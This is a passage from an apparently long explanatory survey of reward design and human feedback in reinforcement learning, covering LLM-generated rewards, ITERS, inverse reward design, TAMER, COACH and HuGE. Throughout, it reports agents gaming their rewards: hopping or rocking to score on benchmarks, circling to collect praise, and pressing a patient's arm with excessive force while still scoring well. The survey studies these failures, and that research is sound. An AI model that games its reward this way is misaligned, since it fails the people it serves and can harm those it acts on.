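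The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that a person had approved. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where guessing would score 50%.

Benchmark rewards can have the same flaw. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined a simulated humanoid's rewards for walking and crawling. Two hand-written programs scored about as well as the best trained agents by hopping backwards and by rocking in place.

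### Language models that write the reward

A language model can do much of the designer's trial and error. In *Eureka* (2023), a person supplies a task description, the environment's source code and a function that scores finished behaviour. The model writes several candidate rewards as code. The system trains an agent on each candidate, scores the agents and keeps the best reward. It then gives the model feedback on how that reward performed and prompts it to write improved versions.

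*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one such round, in which a robot arm has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and a separate agent trained on each for a million steps. The agent with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the one with the worst never succeeded. The model then rewrote the reward code using a record of how each term of the best reward, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training.

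The person still has to supply a correct scoring function, which may be as difficult as writing a reward. In other versions, people judge the behaviour directly. REvolve (Hazra and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of rewards and selects among them using people's preferences between the resulting behaviours. In an interactive version of Text2Reward, a person watches the agent and writes criticisms, which the model uses to revise the reward code.

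*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six of these methods on four sets of simulated tasks, with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best on three of the four sets, but the version tested selected rewards by benchmark score, without human judges, so the result is not evidence that human preferences help. The paper also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped.

High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched videos of the agents and rated how completely and naturally each did its task. On the humanoid tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another simulation, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

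Human judges who rely on video could miss this too. The raters' judgements of completion agreed well with the benchmark on simple table-top tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly on tasks with patients (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). Video doesn't show force, so a person judging a robot that touches people also needs the force readings.

### Diagnosing a failed reward

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined why generated rewards go wrong. It mainly used small grid puzzles in which an agent must, for example, fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025, wrote the hints.

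Two faults recurred. The first, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, occurs when small bonuses outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. One reward function gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The second fault was that the model made errors about the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for the actions. A third fault, hints too small to matter, was rarer.

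Their repair starts with a trial run of 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns the model that the agent may be collecting hints without finishing. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the hints may be too weak. The model then rewrites its code, for up to three rounds, before the full training run. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

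| Puzzle | No hints | Model's first attempt | After diagnosis | Hints written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 squares | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The warnings account for only part of the large gains on the first two puzzles. The repair also gave the model a general list of common mistakes, which the first attempt had lacked. With that list and the raw figures but no specific warnings, the model still reached 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 68.6% and 11.5% with the figures alone.

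Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter comparison, in which the first attempt also had the list and a full description of the environment. They used three language models on two puzzles. Diagnosis raised the average in five of the six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A simple search that generated two rewards, revised the better one twice and kept the best of the four did about as well with the same amount of training. Telling the model about common mistakes at the start is the improvement that takes the least effort, and the evidence for the later warnings remains weak.

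The warnings can also do harm. In tests with simulated running robots, the environment did not define success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while average rewards were around 2,000. The program therefore reported reward hacking in every round, and the model responded by removing useful reward terms. Replacing the warning rule with one that tracked whether rewards were rising stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the running.

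### Turning complaints into penalties

People can often recognise bad behaviour without knowing which reward would prevent it. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, built a system called ITERS for this situation. It repeats five steps:

1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and the program shows the person the ten episodes that scored highest.
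2. The person marks the beginning and end of any unwanted stretch and explains the complaint. The explanation can point to a feature such as speed, to an action such as steering, or to a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".
3. The program makes 10,000 variants of the marked stretch. It keeps whatever the explanation mentions and randomises the rest, so that the explanation does the work of many more examples.
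4. A neural network learns from the variants to predict how many times the person has marked behaviour of this kind.
5. The agent resumes training with that prediction as a penalty:

new reward = original reward − lambda × predicted number of marks

The published formula has a plus sign, but the text describes a penalty. Each repeated complaint adds to the number of marks, so the penalty grows until the behaviour stops. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty is meant to change the best policy.

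In the simplest test, an agent on a grid earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step forward, while turning had no penalty. Any route longer than one step lost more points than the goal earned, so the agent turned on the spot. Correcting this took an average of three marked stretches of behaviour. A stock-keeping agent that ordered too often needed about four. A simulated car that changed lanes too often needed 123, because it could do so in many different ways.

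These experiments used a program in place of a person. It applied a fixed rule and always gave the right explanation, so a real user would probably have to do at least as much work as these numbers indicate. Choosing lambda also still takes some trial and error. The best value ranged from 0.1 to 2 across the three tasks. On the grid, 0.2 worked less well than 0.1, possibly because a strong penalty on every action also discourages good ones.

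ITERS assumes that the person will notice the fault in the agent's highest-scoring episodes. This is a sensible place to look for reward hacking, which earns high scores by definition. But if a car crashes once in a thousand drives, the ten drives the person sees will almost certainly include no crash. The person must also identify the cause correctly. If they blame the car's speed when the real problem was its distance from the car in front, all 10,000 variants will train the agent to correct the wrong behavior.

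### Treating the written reward as evidence

Some faults in a reward go unnoticed because the situation that would reveal them never comes up in training. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training area has only grass and dirt, so the reward doesn't account for lava. A robot that optimizes the reward as written will later drive through lava if that is the shorter route.

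Inverse reward design treats the written reward as a clue to what the engineer wants. It assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour where they tested them:

P(written reward, given the true one) is proportional to exp(beta × V)

V is the true reward earned by the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. Beta measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards would explain the written one.

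Suppose the engineer could have written either "avoid grass" or "prefer grass", and beta is 1. If grass is bad, so that the dirt route is worth 5 and the grass route 3, the engineer writes "avoid grass" with probability exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(3)), or about 88%. If the values are swapped, the probability is 12%. A robot that initially gives the two cases equal probability should therefore assign 88% probability to grass being bad after reading "avoid grass".

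No route in training crosses lava, so the engineer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or deadly. The robot is therefore as uncertain about lava after reading the reward as it was before.

The robot then draws a sample of possible true rewards and picks the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. If the sampled rewards for a square of lava range from −10 to +10, a shortcut across one square could lose 10 points, so the robot prefers a detour that loses 4 points for certain.

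Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps in which 5% of the squares were lava, after training maps with none. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robots, while inverse reward design became harder because it had to reason from routes planned on those labels instead of on the raw numbers. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about the lava, and the robot using inverse reward design went to the target on which both agreed.

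This caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as readily as unfamiliar bad ones. A pot of gold that never appeared in training looks as risky as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the engineer questions. The method also has to solve a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is slow in complex environments, and it can find the true reward only if its list of candidates includes that reward or a close approximation.

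Inverse reward design does not require the engineer to think of lava, but it assumes that they noticed any bad behaviour in training. It would treat the grid agent's turning on the spot as evidence that the engineer wanted turning. ITERS could correct that fault but would not help with lava that no episode had reached. A designer could therefore reasonably use ITERS during training and inverse reward design afterwards.

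Later work tried to make reward design easier for the engineer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and infers a common goal from them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments that would expose a flaw in the reward and shows them to the designer before the agent encounters them in deployment. With a simulated designer, this led to better rewards than choosing random or difficult-looking environments. One of the environments that exposed a flaw was an almost empty road with two other vehicles, which looked easy, but the reward made the car crash.

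## Live praise and criticism as a training signal

Engineers revise a written reward between training runs, but a person can also rate the agent while it practises, using a key, a slider or a spoken "good" or "bad". Researchers call such ratings **evaluative feedback**. The person doesn't need to be able to program or do the task. For example, someone who cannot fly a helicopter can still see when one is being flown badly. Algorithms can turn these ratings into changes in behaviour in several ways, and depending on the method, the same ratings can teach an agent the task or teach it to walk in circles.

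### Praise as points to collect

The simplest method is to add the ratings to the reward and let the agent maximise its return. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people's ratings are suitable for this. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house without entering the garden:

```
path    path     HOUSE
path    garden   garden
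START   garden   garden
```

After each step, the person chose a rating on a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1). Suppose someone gives 0.5 for each correct step, including a step out of the garden, and −0.5 for each step onto a garden square. A dog that walks up, up, right, right to the house is praised four times. A dog that goes up, up, right, down, down, left is praised four times, scolded twice, and ends up back at the start. With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.9, circling forever has a higher return (2.04) than walking to the house (1.72).

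Of the 39 people, 36 gave ratings that added up to a positive total for this lap, and the average total across the whole group was +1.20. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) analysed the same ratings further and found two common styles. Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Sixteen praised any step that stayed on the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth.

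People slowly reduced their praise as a dog improved. In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog whose improvement was programmed in advance. After seven days of perfect walks, the average total rating for a lap was no longer distinguishable from zero, though people still praised each correct step. Ho and colleagues concluded that people use ratings mainly to communicate which actions are right, not as incentives.

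### Predicting the next rating

TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced, avoids the loop by never adding up future ratings. The agent learns to predict the rating for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest case, with a separate estimate for each state and action, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + alpha × (rating − old estimate)

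This is the Q-learning update with the rating as reward and gamma set to 0. In the top middle square, the dog compares the praise it expects for going right with the scolding it expects for going down, and goes right. The method relies on the person to consider the long-term effects of each action. It also needs ratings that separate the right action from the merely acceptable ones. If the person praises every step along the path, the dog will expect as much praise for going back as for going forwards.

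Knox and Stone's agents make no deliberately random moves. Criticism lowers an agent's prediction for an action until another action has a higher one, so the person's ratings drive exploration. If no rating arrives, the agent leaves its predictions unchanged, because the person may have stopped paying attention.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while the most comparable earlier program needed 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents that did better than a tuned SARSA agent for the first five attempts and about equally well afterwards. The five weakest trainers' agents did somewhat worse than SARSA. These early results show that ratings can greatly reduce the practice an agent needs, but they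 don't show that ratings lead to the best final policy.

### Better or worse than before

TAMER treats a rating as a fixed property of an action, but people's standards change. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Each person first watched the dog either walk straight through a forbidden area, take a safe detour or take the shortest safe route. Everyone then rated the same first step of the detour from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 from people who had seen the dog cross the forbidden area, −18.3 from those who had seen the detour and −10.8 from those who had seen the shortest safe route.

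Such ratings resemble the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the average return the agent gets from that state with its current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 once it nearly always takes the best. The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent improves, much as people's praise tapers off.

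MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It uses the rating to change the policy directly:

change in theta = alpha × rating × gradient of log pi(s, a)

Here theta is the policy's adjustable numbers, pi(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and the gradient is the direction of change in theta that makes action a more likely. For example, a policy might have two equally likely actions and one adjustable number, with each action's probability following the same S-shaped formula as a reward model's predicted choice. If alpha is 1, a rating of +1 raises the rated action's probability from 50% to 62%, and a rating of −1 lowers it to 38%.

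Any praise therefore strengthens the action, which is not true of TAMER. Suppose a TAMER agent predicts 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. It stays still and receives a mild +1. With alpha at 0.5, its prediction for staying drops to 2.5, so next time it moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot they had trained to stay whenever it saw a ball. After one weak reward for staying, it drove forward.

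One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, although the robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the trainer taught in parts, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method, as Deep COACH, to agents that learn from raw images from the game Minecraft.

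COACH is mathematically guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if ratings match the advantage on average. To give such ratings, a person has to know how the agent currently behaves. People could judge this well on a small grid in the experiments by Ho and colleagues, where their estimates of a dog's ability had an average correlation of about 0.95 with its true chance of choosing well. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can learn a poor policy even from ratings that follow the advantage. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges whether ratings express the advantage, the immediate reward or the correctness of the action.

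### Labels as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and d the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

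With C = 0.8, each "right" label multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Two labels raise even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. With C = 0.5, the labels are random, and the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many there are.

The agent also learns from the environment's reward, and the algorithm, called Advise, multiplies the action probabilities from the labels by those from experience. For example, if there are two actions, experience alone might give the first a 30% chance of being best, while two net "right" labels alone give it a 94% chance. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for the first action and 0.7 × 0.06 for the second, which rescale to an 87% chance for the first. Further experience can still overturn that. The labels are never added to the reward, so the agent cannot increase its reward by collecting them.

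Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A program supplied the labels, which let them control how many were wrong. With perfect labels after every action, Advise learned faster than three methods that convert labels into numerical rewards. In Pac-Man, when only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise performed about as well as an agent without labels, while the other three methods did worse. Adding the labels to the reward also led to loops in which Pac-Man moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

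The designer has to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 lost most of the labels' benefit. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky in general because a single net label then makes the agent certain about an action, and no amount of experience can correct it. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, so a person who misjudges the same action ten times adds ten pieces of false evidence. Such systematic errors need other remedies. Changing standards cause a related problem, because someone who says "right" to mean "better than last time" is not labelling the best action.

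### What people try to say with a reward

People also use ratings to send messages that none of these formulas covers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The teachers could send a positive or negative reward at any time and attach it to an object by clicking on it. Fifteen of them rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. An empty bowl on the shelf is not progress towards a cake, so the researchers concluded that these people wanted the robot to use the object next. The robot's Q-learning program could not represent advice about the future, so it treated every reward as feedback on what had already happened.

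In a companion paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that people could guide its next action as well as reward past ones. In a second user study, the robot learned significantly better on several measures. Separating guidance from reward worked better than expecting people to use a single signal the way the algorithm required.

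In the first study, 69.8% of each person's rewards were positive on average. Most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Some said they thought it would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have stopped criticising because the robot did not visibly react.

This bias affects the algorithms differently. If praise is summed as reward, it favours long episodes, as +1 per move did on the cliff grid. A TAMER agent whose predictions start at zero may keep repeating the first action that earned praise, as an agent with all-positive shaping hints can. In COACH, adding the same amount to every rating in a state has no effect on average, because the extra pushes towards different actions cancel out. But it makes individual updates noisier, which may matter with only a few minutes of ratings.

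### Which action was the rating for?

MacGlashan and colleagues put the delay between an event and a person's rating of it at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot that decides every 33 milliseconds makes 6 to 24 decisions in that time, so applying the rating to the latest one would usually train the wrong action.

TAMER spreads each rating over recent actions according to the probability that the person meant each of them. In Mountain Car, actions came about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The credit then works out as follows:

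| Action began, seconds before the rating | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 25% |
| 0.45 | 37.5% |
| 0.60 | 37.5% |

COACH shifts each rating back by a fixed number of steps, six on the robot, and applies it to a fading record of earlier actions called an eligibility trace. At each step, the program multiplies the trace by lambda and adds the gradient for the action taken that many steps earlier. Ordinary ratings used a lambda of 0.95, which halves an action's weight in the trace after about 0.45 seconds. A special +4 button used 0.9999, which halves it after almost four minutes. The trainer could therefore use an ordinary rating for a single movement and the +4 button for a whole sequence, such as turning towards a cylinder, approaching it and stopping.

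These corrections depend on assumptions about the person. A tired or distracted trainer reacts later than the formula allows for, and the agent is then penalized for a harmless action. Takeovers have a similar problem because people do not always step in at the same point.

### Fifty people and a learned replacement

Many early experiments relied on a few trainers, often the researchers themselves. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. Each person rated the agent continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale. The program shifted the ratings back by two seconds in a bowling game and by one second in two maze games. The researchers had chosen these delays by trying the system themselves.

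GUIDE goes back to adding the ratings to the environment's reward:

reward = human rating + environment reward

In the mazes, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch a fleeing opponent, it lost 1 point per step and gained 10 for succeeding. The ratings ran from −1 to 1, so a step that did not reach the goal could not earn a total above zero. The step penalty therefore prevented the agent from building up reward by repeating praised actions without reaching the goal, a protection that tasks without such a penalty would lack.

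After ten minutes of ratings in the maze games, agents had success rates up to 30% higher than agents trained with the same algorithm but no human ratings. They reached the same level in half the training time. In the treasure maze they also explored more of the map early on, though the unguided agents later caught up. In bowling, the ratings made little difference. People who scored higher on six short cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes, tended to train better agents.

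While the person was rating, a neural network learned to predict the ratings. After the person left, the network supplied the ratings and the agent trained for another ten minutes. This saves human effort, but the network also learns from the person's lapses of attention and changes of standard. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question how the network rates the agent's behaviour, so the resulting reward is not readable.

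### From ratings to comparisons

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used the ratings from the same 50 people to train a better replacement. They found that nearly identical behaviour often received very different ratings at different times. Suppose a person rates exploring at 0.6 and waiting at 0.2 early on, but later rates them at −0.1 and −0.5. A network trained to predict these numbers gets conflicting targets, while one trained on comparisons learns both times that exploring is better.

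Pref-GUIDE therefore compares ratings only within five-second windows, because a person's standard is unlikely to change much in that time. Each window holds ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the program records a tie. A reward model then learns from the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. This requires no new human work, but, like all equal-length comparisons, the pairs cannot show whether a step deserves a positive or a negative reward. Short windows also exclude comparisons a person might have made between behaviours several minutes apart.

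A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains one model for each of the 50 people. All the models then judge each pair of clips, and a new reward model learns from how strongly they agree.

To compare the methods, Ji and Chen restarted GUIDE's agents from the moment the person left and trained them for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. The individual version beat GUIDE in all three games when it used ratings from the 15 people who had done best on the cognitive tests. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze, which suggests that turning poor ratings into comparisons does not make them reliable.

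Voting did best in every game with either group, and in both mazes it beat a detailed reward written by experts. Part of its advantage over GUIDE may come from using ratings from 50 people instead of one. A fairer test of voting was to compare it with a single model that pooled everyone's comparisons. The pooled model did well in bowling but could not match voting in the mazes, so keeping people's judgements separate until the vote seems to help on harder tasks.

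### A rating arrives after the action

A rating cannot stop the action being rated. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 to 16 metres during a person's reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the person's rating then indicates only that something was bad. Ratings can prevent later harm if the agent recognises similar situations, or if the person can criticise an early warning sign, such as turning towards a cliff. They can also reduce the amount of risky practice. Knox and Stone had this aim when they wrote that a car should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers, but they measured lines cleared in Tetris and time taken in Mountain Car.

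The scores in *Policy Shaping* come closer to measuring training safety, because Frogger loses 500 points when a car hits it. However, Griffith and colleagues reported total points, which combine accidents with speed and success. Their teacher was also a program that did not get tired or react late.

GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE report game scores and success rates, which show that live ratings can help an agent learn and that training can usefully continue without the person. These results do not measure how many dangerous actions the agent tried during training, or whether the finished policy avoids harm in situations that nobody rated. For example, an agent that finds the treasure more often may also hit more walls, and the success rate does not count those collisions.

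## Showing the agent where to explore

If a person's judgements are part of the reward, the agent can learn to pursue that person's mistakes. Potential-based shaping prevents this by later cancelling each hint's contribution to the total reward. Another solution is to leave the reward unchanged and use the judgements only to decide where the agent gathers experience. This rules out bonuses for steps on which a person takes over, because such bonuses would change the reward.

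The best-developed example is Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), from *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023). It suits tasks where the agent must reach a particular state, such as a kitchen with the microwave open. The designer specifies that state separately, and people only help the agent find a way to it.

### Return to a promising state, then explore

A person sees the goal and two states that the agent has already visited, and clicks the state closer to the goal. They can also click "I don't know". If they do nothing for 30 seconds, training continues without them. A neural network called the goal selector learns from these choices to estimate the distance d from each state to the goal. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as a reward model does, but with −d in place of a clip's total reward.

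The loss formula in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* omits the minus signs. Without them, the formula would give closer states higher scores, but the text and the sampling formula treat states with lower scores as closer. The same group's follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), includes them.

Each round of practice then has four steps:

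1. The program picks a visited state to return to, usually one with a small estimated distance.
2. The agent heads there using its current policy, and stops when it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
3. It takes random actions for a fixed number of steps, which may lead to new states.
4. The program relabels the run and trains the policy on it.

In the first step, the probability of picking state s is

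P(s) = exp(−alpha × d(s)) / sum of exp(−alpha × d) over all visited states

Torne and colleagues call alpha a temperature, but it works as the inverse of the usual one. A large alpha makes the program trust the goal selector, and a small alpha makes it choose almost evenly. With three visited states at estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are:

| Alpha | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
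| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

Relabelling lets the policy learn from runs that miss their target. Suppose the cliff robot sets out for G but ends up on the square above it. Its moves still show how to reach that square, so the program stores them as an example of doing so. The policy learns by imitation to predict each move from the robot's current square and a square it reached later. On another run, the robot can return to the square above G, where a random move has a one in four chance of reaching G. The imitation step doesn't use people's answers.

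### Results in simulation and on a robot

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, using a program that answered the questions according to a hand-written distance measure. The table gives the average distance left to the goal after training, in each task's own units.

| Task | HuGE | Relabelling without guidance | Comparisons used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 |
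| Navigating a maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Opening three things in a kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 |

The effect of the guidance is clearest in the middle column, because those agents learned by the same kind of imitation as HuGE. The agents in the last column also used a different learning algorithm, so their results do not isolate the effect of putting the comparisons into the reward. With the hand-written distance as its reward, that algorithm did at least as well as HuGE in the maze but failed at stacking.

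In a test with real people, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers about the kitchen task, taking less than two minutes on average to answer 30 questions. Agents trained with these answers did better than those trained with the program's answers and those trained with 1,670 answers from four people. The larger group also gave more answers, so this does not show that having a wider variety of people helped. The volunteers were acquaintances of the project's collaborators, and 39% had a graduate or professional degree.

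A real robot arm learned to pick up socks and put them down elsewhere after one person gave about 130 answers. Training took 20 hours according to the main text and about 30 according to the appendix. In another experiment, the arm learned to draw the letter U in six hours with 150 answers. Both experiments began with five imperfect demonstrations.

### Can wrong answers spoil the policy?

Torne and colleagues claim that wrong or missing answers slow exploration, but the policy still converges to the best solution. They tested this in the four-room task by adding random noise to the distances the program used to answer. If their noise level of 1 is the standard deviation for each distance, the program would have answered about 36% of comparisons between neighbouring rooms incorrectly. The goal selector then favoured three places, only one of which was the goal. Agents took longer to learn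 but still reached the goal.

By contrast, *SENIOR* (2025) uses people's preferences both to train a reward model and to guide exploration. In its tests on a door lock and a handle, making 10% of the preference answers wrong seriously reduced performance. This supports separating the two uses but doesn't prove that they should be separated, because the tasks and algorithms differ.

Random noise is also a mild test, since someone who misunderstands the layout may favour the wrong room every time. Suppose the only route to the goal passes through the state with an estimated distance of 3 in the example above. With alpha at 1, the agent still returns there on 9% of its runs, but with alpha at 5 it does so on only about one run in 22,000. Soft sampling therefore matters a great deal, because wrong guidance that in theory only slows the agent can in practice stop it from ever reaching the goal.

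The theory has similar limits. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) introduced the imitation method that HuGE builds on. It proves that the method can find the best policy from existing data if each action has a fixed outcome and the policy that gathered the data had some chance of taking every action in every state. Guidance that keeps an agent out of part of the environment can undermine the second condition.

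The first condition fails whenever luck affects the outcome. Suppose a slippery edge route gets the cliff robot to G on half its attempts, while a detour always works. After 100 attempts at each, the records contain 50 successful edge runs and 100 detours. A robot that imitates them takes the edge a third of the time and fails on one run in six. Now suppose people favour the edge squares because they are closer to G, and the robot tries the edge 400 times and the detour 100 times. The records then contain 200 successful edge runs and 100 detours, so the robot takes the edge two-thirds of the time and fails on one run in three. Further practice may reduce this error, but people's answers have changed the policy even though they were never part of its training objective.

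The failed runs do not correct the imbalance, because relabelling turns each one into a successful example of reaching wherever the robot ended up. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) calls this the central limitation of relabelled imitation and adds negative feedback to address it. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) found that marking some states as failures on a one-dimensional grid reduced the bias but made results more variable, so the policies were worse with little data and better with plenty.

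HuGE also depends on restarting each run from a known state. Balsells and colleagues found that, without restarts, HuGE often chose states the agent could not reach, and the agent got trapped. Their system, GEAR, only considers states that the agent has probably learned to reach from its current position. A wheeled robot learned to navigate a living room without restarts, using about ten demonstrations and 453 answers from 40 people over eight hours.

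### When the promising state is dangerous

With epsilon-greedy exploration and epsilon at 0.1, the cliff robot has a 2.5% chance of going over the cliff each time it moves from an edge square. If HuGE sends it to an edge square and then makes it act at random, its first random move has a 25% chance of taking it over. HuGE asks the person only which state is closer to the goal, so edge squares can easily rank highly. Balsells and colleagues acknowledge that such exploration can be unsafe and even catastrophic.

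Shorter bursts of random action would reduce the risk. Torne and colleagues used them in the drawing task, where a wrong stroke stays on the board. But beside a cliff, even one random move can make the agent fall.

Separating guidance from the goal does not make the trained policy safe. If the goal is an open microwave, imitation treats a route that knocks over a glass the same as one that avoids it. The person comparing states cannot correct this, because their answers do not change the goal. The separation does help transparency, since anyone can inspect the goal state, and a map of the goal selector's estimates shows where the agent is likely to explore.

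### Starting from a demonstration

A demonstration requires more skill than a comparison but contains more information. Later states in a demonstration are usually closer to the goal, so a recording of 20 states also provides 190 comparisons for training the goal selector. In the stacking task, imitating five demonstrations left agents 1.91 from the goal on average, and adding HuGE reduced this to 0.01. In the castle task, adding HuGE to imitation reduced the distance from 4.21 to 1.87, but HuGE without demonstrations reached 0.36. Starting from demonstrations can therefore speed up learning without improving the final result.

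Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, used a single recording to guide a robot arm throughout its early practice. If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the relevant stretch of the recorded path, the program returns it to the path, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the recording. Guidance ends once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten such interventions.

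On each of six tasks, including plugging in a USB stick and opening a drawer, the trained policy succeeded in all 50 trials without guidance. A comparable system that started with 20 demonstrations succeeded in 0 to 20 trials after the same training time. The robot also learned to insert a plug in 54 steps, compared with 99 in its teacher's demonstration.

Two tests by Liu and colleagues show how such guidance can go wrong. When the guidance never switched off, the robot's performance at opening the drawer peaked and then declined. When they removed the recovery mechanism but kept the guidance, the robot did worse than with no guidance at all, because the program could steer it into positions close to failure.

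Even a guide that always fails can help if the agent can depart from its example. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the guides are programs, such as route planners, that take turns with the learner in controlling the agent. The training algorithm compares the results of their turns and uses them to adjust the guide's share of control. In one test, the agent had to cross slippery ice with holes. The planner did not account for slipping and never reached the other side. The learner kept the planner's general route but learned to stay clear of the holes, and it crossed in 98.5% of runs. Agents that first imitated the planner and then practised alone never crossed.

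The algorithm also applies a small penalty for using the guide. Without this penalty, the guide kept some control on 13 of 25 other tasks even after the learner had caught up, which kept the learner from improving beyond the guide's level.

Programs can also guide exploration in place of people. In *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent give a robot waypoints and limit where it explored. On three tasks, the robot needed less practice than it did with human corrections.

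### Advice with a stated uncertainty

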